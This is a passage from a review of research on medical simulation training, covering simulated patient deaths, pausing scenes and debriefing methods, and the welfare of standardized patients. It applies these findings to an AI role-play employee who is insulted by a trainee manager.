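Taken at face value, these trials support the protective instructors. Keeping the patient alive did not measurably reduce learning in any trial, may have helped Fraser's students, and spared Khanduja's residents some anxiety.

### Endings that the learner could influence

In the trial reported in *Exposure to Simulated Mortality Affects Resident Performance During Assessment Scenarios* (Goldberg, Samuelson and colleagues, 2017), 50 junior anesthesiology residents went through 12 training scenes. The patient always survived in one group, always died in another, and survived or died depending on the resident's performance in the third, the "variable death" group. Six weeks later everyone returned for four new scenes, in which raters scored their nontechnical skills, such as teamwork and decision-making.

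The variable group scored 45.2, against 41.5 and 42.9 for the two groups with fixed endings, in which the patient died or survived all twelve times regardless of what the residents did. Neither fixed-ending group improved on its scores from before the training. Residents whose patients had always died were also more anxious during the new scenes, at 43 points against 37 in each of the other groups.

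This result fits the prediction that contingency matters more than harshness, and it is the best evidence for that prediction in this field. But it comes from a single trial with only about 15 residents in the successful group. Those residents also saw a mix of deaths and survivals, which might have held their attention even if the endings had not depended on their performance. To rule that out, researchers would need another group in which each resident saw the same sequence of endings as a partner in the variable group, however well the resident performed. Only the partner could then learn from the endings what had worked.

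In *Knowledge retention after simulated crisis*, Burnett, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) divided 48 first-year anesthesiology residents into four groups of 12. Two groups had a senior doctor's support and the other two worked alone. In each pair, the patient could die for one group but not for the other. According to Rajendran and colleagues, residents who had trained with a patient who could die were later quicker to begin treatment and treated the patient better.

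It is unclear whether the deaths depended on the residents' mistakes. Rajendran and colleagues label the groups by whether death was "possible", which suggests that the deaths did depend on them, but a note to the same table describes the patient as certain to die. If death was only a possibility, the threat might have made residents more careful even when the patient survived. Similarly, a simulated employee who could walk out might make a manager more careful even if the employee stays.

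The remaining trial of the three the reviewers counted did not compare death with survival. Goldberg, Silverman and colleagues (2015), in *Learning through simulated independent practice leads to better future performance*, compared 12 residents who managed a scene alone with 12 who had a supervisor. They expected the residents who were free to fail, and so to harm the patient, to do better later, and those residents did. But they had also practiced making decisions by themselves, which could explain the advantage even if the patient's outcome had no effect.

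The three favorable trials and one unfavorable trial therefore provide little evidence about whether a simulated patient's death in itself improves learning. Goldberg's 2015 trial tested independence, and in the 2017 trial results were no better when the patient was certain to die than when the patient was certain to survive. Only Burnett's result may show a benefit from death itself, and it may equally show the benefit of an outcome that depends on the learner. Goldberg, DeMaria and Levine coauthored all three favorable trials, whereas Fraser's team found harm and Khanduja's found no difference. Performance-based endings still need a test by another group of researchers, but none seems to have published one, or any other new randomized comparison of death with survival, between 2024 and 2026.

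### Whether the stress itself teaches

Rajendran and colleagues offer another explanation for the mixed results. They cite the idea, usually credited to the psychologists Yerkes and Dodson, that people perform best under moderate stress. They add that stress hormones released around the time of learning can strengthen a memory, but hours later they can suppress the storage of unrelated information. Simulation educators expect much of the learning to happen in the debriefing, so a death just before it might help people remember the discussion. On this account, a skilled debriefer can make a simulated death useful to selected students.

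That may be true, but these trials did not test it. None of them varied when the stress occurred or selected students by how well they cope with it. A curve that rises and then falls can also fit any result after the fact, because a researcher can place learners who improved near the peak and learners who got worse past it.

Goldberg's 2017 trial gives some reason to doubt that stress caused the improvement. At the assessment, the residents who had improved were no more anxious than those whose patients had always survived, and the residents who were more anxious had not improved. Physiological measures are also hard to interpret. Khanduja's residents said they were more anxious after a death, but their salivary cortisol did not differ. DeMaria and colleagues found a difference in heart rate but not in two stress hormones.

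Stress can interfere with a task while someone is doing it. *Influence of emotions on clinical performance in acute care*, a review, links negative emotions to worse performance in five of nine studies in simulated or educational settings. In one of these, paramedic trainees calculated drug doses less accurately under high stress. *Association between cortisol levels and performance in clinical simulation* reports more mixed results, with worse performance under stress in some studies and no link in others. Both reviews mostly concern performance under pressure rather than what people remember later. A manager might handle a shouting employee badly and still remember the lesson.

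Learners' opinions are a poor substitute for a later test. In *When the Mannequin Dies, Creation and Exploration of a Theoretical Framework* (Tripathy, Miller and colleagues, 2016), 69% of survey respondents said that a manikin's death had enhanced their learning, but the trials with fixed endings found no such gain. Confidence ratings are also hard to interpret. *Does the unexpected death of the manikin in a simulation* (Weiss, Jaffrelot and colleagues, 2017) compared 27 medical students whose instructors had warned them that the manikin might die with 29 who received no warning. The two groups felt equally able to handle a cardiac arrest, and both felt more able after the debriefing. The researchers concluded that the death had not damaged confidence, but every student saw the patient die, so the comparison can show only that the warning made little difference.

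### How far an insulted employee resembles a dying patient

Khanduja's trial varied how bad the ending was, but the residents' actions did not affect it in either group. The trial therefore doesn't support making an AI employee forgive every insult, even though residents did no worse with the gentler ending. Khanduja and colleagues say that a death caused by a learner's action or inaction is a separate research question, and that letting a patient survive harmful treatment might well teach the wrong thing.

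Another problem with the comparison is that a patient's survival is unrealistic only if the treatment should have killed the patient. Nearly all of Khanduja's residents held a certificate in advanced life support, so many of them probably treated the patient well enough for survival to be plausible. For those residents, the trial compared a plausible survival with a death that their treatment did not warrant. The equivalent in the management example is a courteous manager whose employee either stays or storms out for no reason. The trial did not test the equivalent of a manager who says "you're useless, stop talking" and is thanked.

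Learners also infer different things from different bad endings. Khanduja and colleagues, citing Tripathy and colleagues, argue that when a manikin dies, learners mainly want to know what they did wrong. A resident who did nothing wrong can search for the mistake indefinitely, which may be why an unexplained death felt so threatening. A manager whose employee walks out after being insulted can easily find the mistake. The same amount of distress might be more useful to the manager, provided the employee's reaction makes the reason clear.

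Another difference is that a manager can still apologize to an employee who has left the room, whereas a learner can do nothing more for a dead patient. Fraser's result may therefore overstate the harm an employee's departure would do. It could also understate that harm, because a walkout, unlike a patient's death, is a personal judgment on the learner.

The largest difference is motive. A resident who gives the wrong drug wants the patient to live, so the death is unwelcome as well as informative. A trainee who insults the employee through lack of skill is in a similar position. But a boundary tester may want a dramatic reaction, so a walkout could reward them. A contemptuous trainee may be glad that the employee has left. In either case, even if the employee walked out whenever insulted and never otherwise, the walkout could encourage more insults. The trials of simulated death do not cover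 these cases, because their participants were clinicians and students trying to save the patient.

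## Trials of pausing a scene, and the design of the debriefing

A time-out allows a coach to deal with an insult without making the employee forgive it. But it also interrupts the scene, which many simulation instructors, as a rule of thumb, avoid unless strictly necessary. They worry that a stop lowers fidelity and that learners will engage less when the scene resumes. Alinier and Oriot, who accept a good deal of other artifice, advised in 2017 against debriefing in the middle of a scenario. *Healthcare Simulation Standards of Best Practice Facilitation* (DiGregorio, Todd and colleagues, 2025), which is official guidance, is more relaxed and allows a scene to run with or without interruption, depending on the learners' level and the goals of the exercise.

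### Two interruptions, tested four weeks later

Schober, Kistemaker and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of post-scenario debriefing versus stop-and-go debriefing in medical simulation training*, call the rule an unsupported dogma. They knew of only one earlier comparison, in which learners rated debriefing after the scene as more effective. Those ratings may have had little to do with timing, because the instructors who stopped the scene also told learners what to do, while those who waited encouraged them to reflect.

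In their own trial, the team randomized 50 medical students to two groups that received the same reflective kind of debriefing for about the same total time. Each student had to recognize cardiac arrest in a ward patient, represented by a manikin, and then begin resuscitation. One group talked with an instructor for about 15 minutes at the end. The other had three five-minute talks, two that interrupted the scene (before starting resuscitation and after the first electric shock) and one at the end. Four weeks later everyone repeated the scene without an instructor in the room, and two researchers scored the videos on a scale from −28 to 32.

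Among the 48 students with usable recordings, the interrupted group averaged 23.75 and the other group 24.10, a difference of −0.35 points (95% interval −2.46 to 1.77). The researchers had specified that a difference of 3 points would matter, and the whole interval lies between −3 and 3. This suggests that the methods are equivalent for practical purposes, although the researchers had not designed the trial to test equivalence. The margin was also generous. Three points is only 5% of the scale, but it equals the standard deviation the researchers expected in the students' scores.

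The stops came at fixed moments, regardless of what the student was doing, so the trial didn't test the effect of stopping learners because of something they had just done. Stopping the manager right after an insult implies criticism, and the manager may resume the scene embarrassed or annoyed. A break can also disrupt a conversation in a way it doesn't disrupt a resuscitation. If the manager is supposed to be learning restraint, the irritation may have cooled by the time the employee speaks again. The students were also retested on the same emergency, which measured what they remembered but not whether they could apply it to a new case.

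### Stop, correct, repeat

*Rapid cycle deliberate practice* involves far more stopping. Hunt and colleagues introduced it in 2014 to train pediatric residents in resuscitation. Learners often run the scene once without interruption. On the next run, the instructor stops them at an error, briefly tells them what to change, rewinds the scene and lets them retry. They move on to something harder only once they get it right. A manager who said "you're useless, stop talking" would be told at once what was wrong with the remark and would try again from the moment the employee began to explain.

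De Castro, Coriolano and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rapid-cycle deliberate practice versus after-event debriefing clinical simulation in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* that learners may take correction less defensively when it is constant and minor. If so, a stop after an insult will feel less like a punishment in a course where the coach also stops people for small faults such as mumbling.

Several recent trials have compared this method with an uninterrupted scene followed by a debriefing. De Castro's team taught physicians in São Paulo. Raper, Khoury and colleagues taught new residents in Alabama (*Rapid Cycle Deliberate Practice Training for Simulated Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation in Resident Education*, 2024). Coelho, Farhat and colleagues retested pediatric residents after five to six weeks (*Rapid cycle deliberate practice versus postsimulation debriefing in pediatric cardiopulmonary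 resuscitation training*, 2024), and Flood, Mittga and colleagues followed interns for a year (*Rapid Cycle Deliberate Practice Compared With Traditional Simulation Debriefing for Resuscitation Skills*, 2025). Colman, Wiltrakis and colleagues ran the trial closest to the manager's task, using a simulated emergency to teach hospital staff teamwork and communication (*A comparison of rapid cycle deliberate practice and traditional reflective debriefing*, 2024).

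| Trial | Learners | Same-day result of rapid cycle practice | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Castro and colleagues | 76 physicians in 9 teams | Better: chest compressions filled 80% of the arrest, against 64% | No later test |
| Raper and colleagues | 55 residents in 10 teams | Better on one of nine timings: gaps between compressions of 6 seconds, against 14 | No later test |
| Colman and colleagues | 164 staff in 28 workshops | Both groups improved; neither method clearly better | No later test |
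| Coelho and colleagues | 62 residents in 15 groups | No reliable difference | No reliable difference; both groups slowed down |
| Flood and colleagues | 28 interns | Better only for interns whose repeat session came at three months | No overall difference over the year |

The immediate results slightly favor frequent stopping. De Castro's comparison included nine teams, and the people who timed the videos could tell how each team had trained. In Colman's trial, ratings of communication rose by 2.2 points on a five-point scale with rapid cycle practice and by 1.4 with ordinary debriefing. However, the researchers assigned groups by workshop date, the raters had run the sessions, and the analysis did not directly test the difference between the groups.

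Any advantage of rapid cycle training seems to fade. Coelho's residents took 36 seconds to begin compressions before the training, 23 seconds just after it and 34 seconds at the later test. With ordinary debriefing the times were 31, 19 and 28 seconds, so both groups lost most of what they had gained. *Rapid Cycle Deliberate Practice in Healthcare Simulation* (Ng, Primiani and Orchanian-Cheff, 2021) summarizes a 2018 trial with 34 interns in which the rapid cycle group led at first but declined more steeply, and the groups scored about the same after four months. In a 2019 trial on treating sepsis, rapid cycle learners had still improved more from their starting level after three to four months, though Coelho and colleagues consider its results on retention unclear. Flood's exception at three months comes from one of four small subgroups and could easily be due to chance.

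The trials give little reason to think that pausing a scene harms learning. They also don't show that pausing by itself helps, because rapid cycle practice combines pauses with direct instruction and another attempt.

Two trials come closer to testing a pause for thought. Lee, Donkers and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Reflective Pauses on Performance in Simulation Training*, gave half of 72 medical students guided pauses during emergency tasks. The pauses reduced mental load and improved what the researchers called secondary performance, but left primary performance unchanged. Glowski, Grotewold and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of reflection-through-action on collaborative clinical reasoning skills*, divided 110 dental students into 12 teams. Half the teams stopped for ten minutes during a first emergency and wrote down what could go wrong with the patient and how well they were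 working together. Expert ratings of the two groups did not differ in a second emergency, but an analysis of the students' conversations found that the teams that had paused connected their suggestions more closely with plans and actions. Those teams had also received a different debriefing between the two emergencies, so the pause may not have caused this difference.

### Time-outs in conversations

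Nearly all of these studies cover training in resuscitation or other emergency care. Resuscitation has a known sequence, so a coach can say exactly which step came late. Raper and colleagues consider the evidence for rapid cycle practice strongest for procedures and for tasks that follow an algorithm. A manager practicing a conversation with an employee can follow a simple rule against insults, but there are many good ways to interrupt a long explanation, and the one the coach prefers may sound false coming from that manager.

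Teachers of communication have used time-outs for more than twenty years, yet no randomized trial seems to have isolated their effect. The nearest study, *Rapid-cycle deliberate practice* (Ahmed, Weaver and colleagues, 2020), used stop-and-retry training to teach 22 emergency residents to tell families of a death. The residents' confidence, knowledge and performance all rose, but the study had no comparison group, and four hours of almost any sensible practice might have raised them. Oncotalk, a course for cancer specialists, also uses "time outs" and "do-overs", according to a participant's account published by the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). *Efficacy of communication skills training for giving bad news* (2007) compared participants before and after the whole course, so it could not isolate the effect of the time-outs.

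A replay can at least let a trainee compare two responses to the same moment and see what each leads to. WHYY's *Training provides glimpse into doctors’ struggles with tough patient conversations* describes a trainee telling an actor that his character has only weeks to live. She moved too quickly to planning, so the coach stopped her and the pair resumed from the moment the patient heard the news. This time she stayed silent for about 15 seconds, and the patient himself asked what to do next.

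*Analysis of role-play in medical communication training using a theatrical device* (Jacobsen, Baerheim and colleagues, 2006) describes a University of Bergen course that includes aggressive patients and in which the teacher calls all the time-outs. The teacher stops the scene when a student struggles, when the conversation could go several ways, or when it is going too smoothly. The actress becomes unresponsive while the class discusses the patient in front of her, and then another student takes over as the doctor. Jacobsen and colleagues analyzed a demonstration of the method and did not measure learning. Changing students has a drawback in scenes involving abuse, because a student who insults the patient never has to repair the harm.

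Unlike the workshop run by Shenai and colleagues, the Bergen rule at least does not depend on students to call time-outs. In the training script *Drill for Small Group Educators*, the educator invites learners to call a time-out whenever they are unsure what to say, and warns them that the educator may call one too. That warning seems essential in a course where someone might become abusive. A human SP may also need the right to stop the scene, for reasons unrelated to teaching.

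### Rescuing a scene without stopping it

A facilitator can often redirect a scene without pausing it. In 2010 Dieckmann and three colleagues gave the name *scenario life savers* to interventions, made from inside or outside the fiction, that rescue a scene when it does not go as expected. DiGregorio and colleagues apply the term to unplanned cues given in response to a learner's unexpected action. They want facilitators to preserve fidelity by delivering cues through means such as a laboratory result, a phone call from another department or a relative's comment.

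In a simulation run by Shenai and colleagues, actors played a patient who demanded a controlled drug for insomnia. Several students promised him alprazolam, a sedative, which calmed him and ended the exercise early. Some of the actors said they had not known how to go on. The team's solution was for the actor to tell the student afterwards that the drug was a poor choice. A phone call from a pharmacist questioning the prescription might have kept the scene going.

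In the scene with the insulted employee, a life saver inside the fiction could be a knock at the door, or the employee asking whether they should continue after lunch. From outside the fiction, the software could display a note that the employee has stopped explaining. Any of these would give a flustered manager time to recover. But a knock at the door is unconnected to the insult, and if it comes whenever the manager turns nasty, the manager will escape the consequences. The employee's request for a break is better because the manager can trace it to the remark. A life saver is less suitable if the trainee insults the employee again after the break, because by then somebody needs to say openly that this is abuse.

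### What to settle before the scene

The prebriefing determines whether a later stop seems fair to participants. DiGregorio and colleagues want facilitators to set ground rules, acknowledge that the situation is simulated, tell participants that mistakes may happen and the group will reflect on them, and explain how participants will be assessed. The aim is *psychological safety*, the confidence that one can make and discuss a mistake without being humiliated. Glennie (2025), in *Undergraduate nursing students perceptions of debriefing sessions*, treats a safe setting as essential for later reflection.

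An overly vague rule against abuse could damage that safety. A manager who worries that any harsh sentence counts as misconduct may say only pleasant things and learn nothing about giving criticism. The prebriefing could say that clumsy or harsh wording is a normal part of practice, that the coach may stop the scene to work on it, and that slurs, threats and sexual remarks are outside the exercise. Colman and colleagues told their rapid cycle groups that they would be stopped and asked to repeat things, and promised all participants that their managers would not hear about their individual performance.

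Most of this advice rests on theory and experience, and the advance warning that Weiss and colleagues tested made little difference to confidence. Some evidence suggests that frequent stops need not make learners feel threatened. Raper's residents rated the stress of taking part at 2.4 out of 5 after rapid cycle training and 2.9 after uninterrupted training, and Schober's two groups reported similar stress. However, low stress is not the same as safety, and neither trial involved stopping learners for insulting someone.

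### Reactions, analysis and summary

A common format for debriefing has three phases. In the *reactions* phase, learners say how the scene felt, which releases strong emotion and shows the coach what is on their minds. In the *analysis* phase, which takes up most of the time, learners and coach establish what happened, compare it with what the learner intended, and look for the thinking that connects the two. In the *summary* phase, learners say in their own words what they will do next time.

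During the analysis, many instructors use *advocacy-inquiry*, in which they state an observation and a concern about it, then ask for the learner's reasoning. Schober's instructors used it to raise points that the student had missed. The method avoids two common mistakes: asking only "How do you think that went?", which leaves the learner to guess what the instructor disapproves of, and saying only that a remark was abusive, which doesn't let the instructor find out why the learner made it.

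Colman and colleagues write that rapid cycle practice focuses on what the learner is doing, while reflective debriefing focuses on why. The reason may hardly matter when chest compressions start late, as long as the next ones come sooner, but it matters a great deal for an insult, because the same words can come from clumsiness, curiosity, contempt or distress, and each needs a different remedy. This is a better argument for reflective debriefing than the trials offer. The trials compared whole packages, and facilitators in de Castro's study could choose between advocacy-inquiry and direct feedback, so nobody can tell which method produced the results.

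### Feedback from the employee or from the actor

A role player can give feedback as the character or as themselves. In the workshop run by Shenai and colleagues, the actors could leave the role during a seven-minute debriefing. The student observing the scene asked the interviewing student what had gone well and what could improve, then asked the actor the same questions. The actor had filled in a form listing the de-escalation techniques. Many students named this feedback as a strength of the session.

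In Bergen the class also interviews the patient in role. Students may ask what she experienced during the consultation, but the teacher tells them not to ask her to evaluate the doctor. This method suits the employee who went silent. In the interview, the employee might explain that they had been about to mention a fault in the reporting system and then decided not to. A manager who took the silence for agreement would learn that the insult had kept the employee from mentioning the fault, and the scene itself could stay realistic.

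Feedback out of role is better for judging technique. It also lets a human SP say that a remark was unpleasant for them as the actor, which they can't convey in character. Neither Shenai's team nor Jacobsen's compared the two kinds of feedback, so the case for using both rests on the different things they can reveal.

An AI partner complicates the interview in role because the model has no hidden feelings to report. It generates a plausible account when the manager asks, and if the model is agreeable, that account may be that no harm was done. The designer can prevent this by writing down beforehand what the employee knows and what an insult would make them withhold. A separate AI coach can then assess the manager's technique, as in the CARE trial of practice and feedback for novice counselors.

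### The insult, from time-out to replay

Suppose the manager says, "you're useless, stop talking," the employee falls silent, and the manager carries on about deadlines. The software then pauses the employee's role, and a coach with a visibly different name and style takes over. Without yet judging the manager's character, the coach says that calling the employee useless was an insult and that it seems to have ended the employee's explanation of why the reports are late. The coach then asks what the manager was trying to achieve.

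The answer determines what happens next:

- A manager who wanted to get back to the dates has a problem of skill. The coach can ask two questions from Shenai's time-out script: what the manager wants to achieve on returning to the scene, and what words would do it.
- One who was curious about how the software would react needs a reminder of the fiction contract and a choice between continuing seriously and stopping.
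- If the manager replies that the employee really is useless, better phrasing will not be enough. The coach can separate the late reports from the verdict on the person, and ask what staff will hide from a manager who talks to them like that. A human instructor may need to take over.
- A manager who says that they can't cope should get a break before any further practice.

People can misreport their motives, especially to software that keeps a record, so the coach should treat the answer as a starting point.

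A replay can start after the insult or before it. If it starts after, the employee is still hurt, and the manager has to apologize and persuade the employee to resume explaining. If it starts before, the manager can practice interrupting without contempt. Rapid cycle practice normally rewinds, which is fine for a missed pulse check, but here rewinding also erases the harm, which a manager can't do at work. It would make sense for the manager to attempt the repair first and rewind afterwards.

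After the scene, the debriefing begins with the manager's reactions, which may include resentment at being stopped. In the analysis, the coach returns to the exact words and asks what the manager was thinking just before saying them. Perhaps the employee's explanation sounded like an excuse the manager had heard many times. The manager then asks the employee, in role, what the remark changed. In the summary, the manager might resolve to say "let me stop you there" and ask about one specific report. If there is time, a new scene with a different employee would show whether the manager can do this without a prompt.

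### Correcting at once or waiting

Schober and colleagues give the usual arguments for stopping a scene early, which are that learners remember what they just did and can correct an error before they repeat it. *Complexity in simulation-based education* adds that learners who know how a scene ended tend to reinterpret their decisions to fit the ending, so pausing before the outcome may reveal more of what they actually thought. For example, a manager whose employee has already resigned may insist that the employee was always going to leave.

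Waiting has advantages that the resuscitation trials could not measure. The manager may notice the silence and apologize unprompted, as managers must at work, where there is no coach. Stopping early removes that chance and leaves less evidence about what caused the insult. In *Alternating between active and passive facilitator roles in simulated scenarios*, a nursing student recalled a resuscitation in which the facilitator did not step in, and expected always to remember the feeling of not knowing what to do. Students described such moments as both terrible and pivotal. However, a vivid memory does not prove that practice improved, and a distressed manager might remember only the humiliation.

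Since the trials found no lasting difference between stopping and waiting, the decision can depend on who would be hurt by the delay. With an AI employee, a coach can usually wait one or two more exchanges after a single insult, and step in if the manager ignores the employee's reaction or repeats the remark. Threats, slurs, sexual remarks and signs of distress in the trainee justify stopping immediately. So does a human SP's wish to stop, even if the manager might have learned something by continuing.

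## Surveys, interviews and standards on the welfare of human role players

Letting an SP stop a scene puts the SP's welfare ahead of what the manager might still have learned from it. How often the two conflict depends on how the work affects SPs. An actor who plays a humiliated employee six times in an afternoon may go home miserable even if every trainee was polite, because the role itself is draining. If a trainee calls the actor useless and the actor suspects the trainee meant it, the actor has been mistreated. Researchers have measured strain from the role several times but have hardly studied mistreatment.

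### Strain from the role

van Dalen, Rethans and Bokken (2004), in *Performance-related stress symptoms in simulated patients*, surveyed everyone who had worked as an SP at Maastricht University in the Netherlands over one year. Of the 84% who replied, 73% had experienced stress symptoms from playing patients. The average was four symptoms per SP, but they were fairly mild, at 2.2 on a five-point scale. The researchers had not expected so many, and they could not link the symptoms to burnout or to any of the other factors they examined.

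In later focus groups at Maastricht, most of the 35 SPs described negative effects, which passed quickly and did not spoil their enjoyment of the work. The effects depended on the emotional complexity of the role, the number of consecutive performances, and the students. Long runs also seem to have affected role players in a British examination for general practitioners. Denney, Wakeford and colleagues found that a third of them had stressful symptoms by the end of three days, although the role players considered the schedule acceptable.

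A role can also affect the body. Rybak, Decavele and colleagues (2025), in *When simulation becomes physical*, asked SPs at Sorbonne University in Paris whether they had developed symptoms matching their role, such as abdominal pain after playing someone with a damaged abdominal artery. On the day of the examination, 12% had such symptoms, with a median intensity of 30 out of 100. About 20% of those who answered both surveys reported symptoms that day or in the following week. Only three people saw a doctor about them.

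SPs who had personally had a similar condition had about three times the odds of developing symptoms. If 17% of the other SPs had symptoms, for example, about 39% of those with a personal history would have had them, though the interval is wide and corresponds to a range of 21% to 59%. The study also had no comparison group. Some people have a stomachache in any given week, and being asked about stomachaches may lead someone who has just acted one to connect the two.

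About a fifth of the Paris SPs did not want to return the following year. This was unrelated to whether they had symptoms, and the survey did not establish what put them off. The 15 SPs interviewed in Tehran for *Standardized patients’ experience of participating in medical students’ education* felt valued, but also felt guilty about taking payment and feared other people's judgment.

These studies suggest that strain is common but usually mild and brief. They do not show how much of it came from the way students behaved.

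### Direct evidence of mistreatment

No survey seems to have measured how often learners insult, harass or roughly handle SPs. The most direct evidence comes from small interview studies.

Shange-Goba and Willemse (2025), in *Experiences of simulated patients in clinical skills laboratory*, interviewed eight women who worked as simulated patients (SPs) for a South African nursing department. One, aged 32, felt that some students looked down on her because she was young, though this had happened only a few times. Another described some students as arrogant and said they refused to tidy the equipment when she told them to. Younger SPs said such attitudes made it harder to perform well. One SP also reported bruising after a student, perhaps out of clumsiness, pressed too hard while checking for a pulse.

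There is even less evidence on racist remarks. *Understanding disparities in simulation through minority stress theory* (2026) warns that learners may make biased assumptions about SPs because of their race, accent or appearance, but the paper is conceptual and does not count incidents. In North American interviews by Last and colleagues, discussed below, one SP wanted teachers to be able to recognize when a learner had asked something in an offensive way. None of these studies describes a trainee deliberately abusing an SP the way the manager abuses the employee.

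This lack of evidence does not mean that abuse is rare. Shange-Goba and Willemse recommend a formal system for SPs to report discomfort and conflict. A program without one may never hear about most incidents. Interviews with current staff also tend to miss SPs who left because of mistreatment. *Moulage safety practice around the world* also notes an absence of data on adverse physical reactions to moulage, the make-up that imitates wounds and illness.

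### Sexuality and power in physical examinations

The most detailed account of learners crossing SPs' boundaries comes from Queen's University Belfast. For *Blurred boundaries* (2018), Kearney, Gormley and colleagues held five focus groups in 2013 with 22 SPs (13 men and 9 women), most of them over 60. The SPs mainly discussed ordinary examinations of the chest, abdomen and groin pulse, as well as breast examinations, which some of the women had chosen to help teach.

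The SPs saw consent as something they negotiated throughout an examination. They expected students to watch their reactions and adjust. An extra student joining the session could change what an SP had agreed to. Problems arose mostly between male students and female SPs, and one woman mentioned intimidation as well as "the sexual thing". Another woman recalled students who pulled back the curtains and left her lying there "like a piece of meat".

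One student recited a textbook instruction to undress, "ideally nipples to knee". SPs refused requests like this, sometimes looking to the tutor to make sure the student withdrew them. One SP would uncover only part of her abdomen and tell the student that this was enough. Such a refusal sets a boundary in character, since a real patient could say the same thing. It protects the SP and teaches the student that patients may refuse.

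However, some SPs put up with discomfort because they thought it helped students. One male SP encouraged nervous students to touch him until touching no longer bothered them. Kearney and colleagues worry that SPs who submit to a script may teach students that patients have little power. A simulated employee who accepts every insult could similarly teach managers that staff have little power.

The study also shows that fear of misconduct can reduce learning. Some students were so anxious to avoid seeming improper that they did not examine the SP fully, and some tried to take the groin pulse through the SP's shorts. A vague rule against abuse could inhibit managers in the same way.

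The researchers were doctors and clinical teachers whom the SPs knew, which may have made some SPs more guarded. They did not interview students or test what the students learned, so their argument about future patients remains a plausible interpretation.

### The freedom to refuse a role

*Engaging and supporting standardized patients involved in equity-seeking healthcare training* (Sheth et al., 2025), a study led from McMaster University, reports interviews with 15 SPs, ten in Canada and five in the United States. All had worked on simulations about equity and inclusion, where roles include transgender patients and people in sex work. The strain of playing such roles and mistreatment by learners are hard to separate, because a clumsy question about the character may also apply to the SP.

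The SPs wanted to know what a role involved before they accepted it. One realized only as the work began that she could not do the role she had accepted. Some were unsure "how far is too far" during a scene, and they valued trainers who settled this beforehand and checked on them later. They also wanted permission to call time-outs, which can give an SP a way out as well as giving a manager time to think. Another SP did not know she had anything to talk through until her trainer scheduled a debriefing, which suggests that offering one may not be enough.

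Rybak and colleagues suggest that programs could reduce symptoms among SPs by choosing people who have not experienced the condition they portray. Last's participants objected to such screening, and one called it "a bit patronizing" for a program to make the decision for her. SPs from marginalized groups also appreciated being offered roles they could identify with, if someone listened to their suggestions about the case. A program can respect both positions by telling SPs that personal experience may raise their risk and letting them choose.

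An SP's circumstances can limit that choice. Last and colleagues note that SPs may accept a harmful role because they need the money or fear letting people down. *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience* (Davies, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation center where 76 of the 80 SPs had casual contracts. An SP on such a contract might reasonably worry that refusing one role will lead to fewer offers.

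### A hundred hours of observation in Copenhagen

Even an SP who is free to stop may not want to. *Pre-roling* (Iuul, Dieckmann and Bruun, 2026) reports on four months of fieldwork at a simulation center in Copenhagen. Iuul observed about 100 hours of work, talked informally with 31 of the center's 38 SPs, and interviewed nine of them for one to two hours each. All the SPs were medical students. Some played patients in bed, while others voiced a manikin from behind a one-way window.

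The SPs put so much effort into their performances that they sometimes compromised their own physical and mental well-being. To the researchers' surprise, they played down this danger and worried more about breaking the illusion. The paper does not report how many SPs felt this way. Medical students may also be unusually eager to please the clinicians running a scene, because they hope to join the same profession. Even so, the finding is a reason not to rely on SPs to protect themselves, since an actor who fears spoiling the scene may tolerate an insult that a real employee would protest.

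The same commitment to the illusion can weaken the lesson. One SP played a patient being wheeled along a hospital corridor by a team that had forgotten the oxygen. They noticed only when the script required her to need it, so they pretended to give it to her. She did not know whether the exercise was meant to teach them to pack the right equipment or to work together when something went wrong, and she played along with the imaginary mask. The facilitator stressed the missing oxygen when they returned, but the team had not experienced the consequence of forgetting it, as they would have if she had passed out.

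The SP's cooperation made the scene less realistic without protecting anyone. It also meant that the outcome no longer depended on what the team did, because the patient did as well without oxygen as she would have with it. An AI employee that stays pleasant after an insult has the same effect. This is one SP's recollection, though, and nobody tested whether seeing her collapse would have helped the team remember the oxygen.

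Iuul and colleagues attribute such problems partly to facilitators who do not explain enough beforehand. Their remedy, *pre-roling*, is a conversation between the SP and the facilitator before the scene. It borrows from the actor Simon Callow and the anthropologist Kirsten Hastrup, who divide a performance into four aspects. The facilitator, like a theater director, is mainly responsible for three of them:

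- *Meaning* is the purpose of the scene, including the most important learning goal.
- *Narrative* is what happened earlier and how events should develop.
- *Style* covers pace, pressure and how obvious the cues should be.

The fourth aspect, *character*, is mainly up to the SP, who decides how the person talks and reacts. The researchers added a fifth topic, education, which includes the division of tasks and the SP's welfare. The two agree on signals for redirecting or stopping the scene, such as a cough, a code word or a tug on a toe. They can also set limits on touch, emotional intensity and aggressive language.

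Before the scene about late reports, the facilitator might explain that the main goal is for the manager to notice harm, so the SP would know not to smooth over an insult. For a nervous beginner, the facilitator and SP could agree that the employee will show hurt more plainly than a real employee might. The SP could also say which words would make them stop. Most of this could go into an AI character's written instructions, since the character cannot look to a facilitator for guidance when the scene's purpose is unclear.

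SPs, facilitators and course developers gave feedback on the framework while Iuul was developing it, and SPs welcomed its clarity. The paper does not test whether pre-roling reduces harm to SPs or improves learning. Iuul designed the framework for a center where scenes and partners change often, and the researchers expect it to be less useful where both stay the same.

### Rules for refusing, stopping and leaving a role

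The main professional standards are *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* (Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, 2017). They are based on several rounds of discussion among experts, so they represent professional judgment more than experimental evidence. Practice 1.1.4 lets SPs opt out of any activity they feel is not appropriate for them. Practice 1.1.7 requires programs to tell SPs and clients (the schools or other groups that hire them) the criteria and process for ending a simulation they consider harmful. Practice 1.1.8 requires time and a process for de-roling, debriefing or both.

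The University of Toronto's *Standardized Patient Safety Information for Educators and External Clients* (revised October 2025) applies to one university's program. ASPE's criteria for accrediting programs (2026) condense the 2017 standards into broader elements.

| Protection | Lewis and colleagues, 2017 standards | University of Toronto, October 2025 | ASPE, 2026 accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
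| Refusing | SPs may opt out of any activity | SPs need not do anything outside their trained role that causes discomfort | SPs get enough information to decide before taking a role |
| Stopping a scene | The program explains the criteria and process | SPs may stop any encounter at any time if uncomfortable | No separate element |
| Leaving the role | Time and a process for de-roling or debriefing | Tutors check on SPs during and after breast and urology examinations | Time and processes for de-roling and debriefing |
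| Reporting harm | A process for SPs and clients | Links to university policies on harassment and violence | No separate element |
| Learners' conduct | Training for SPs in handling unexpected behavior | Learners must treat SPs with the respect due to real patients | Training for SPs in handling unexpected behavior |

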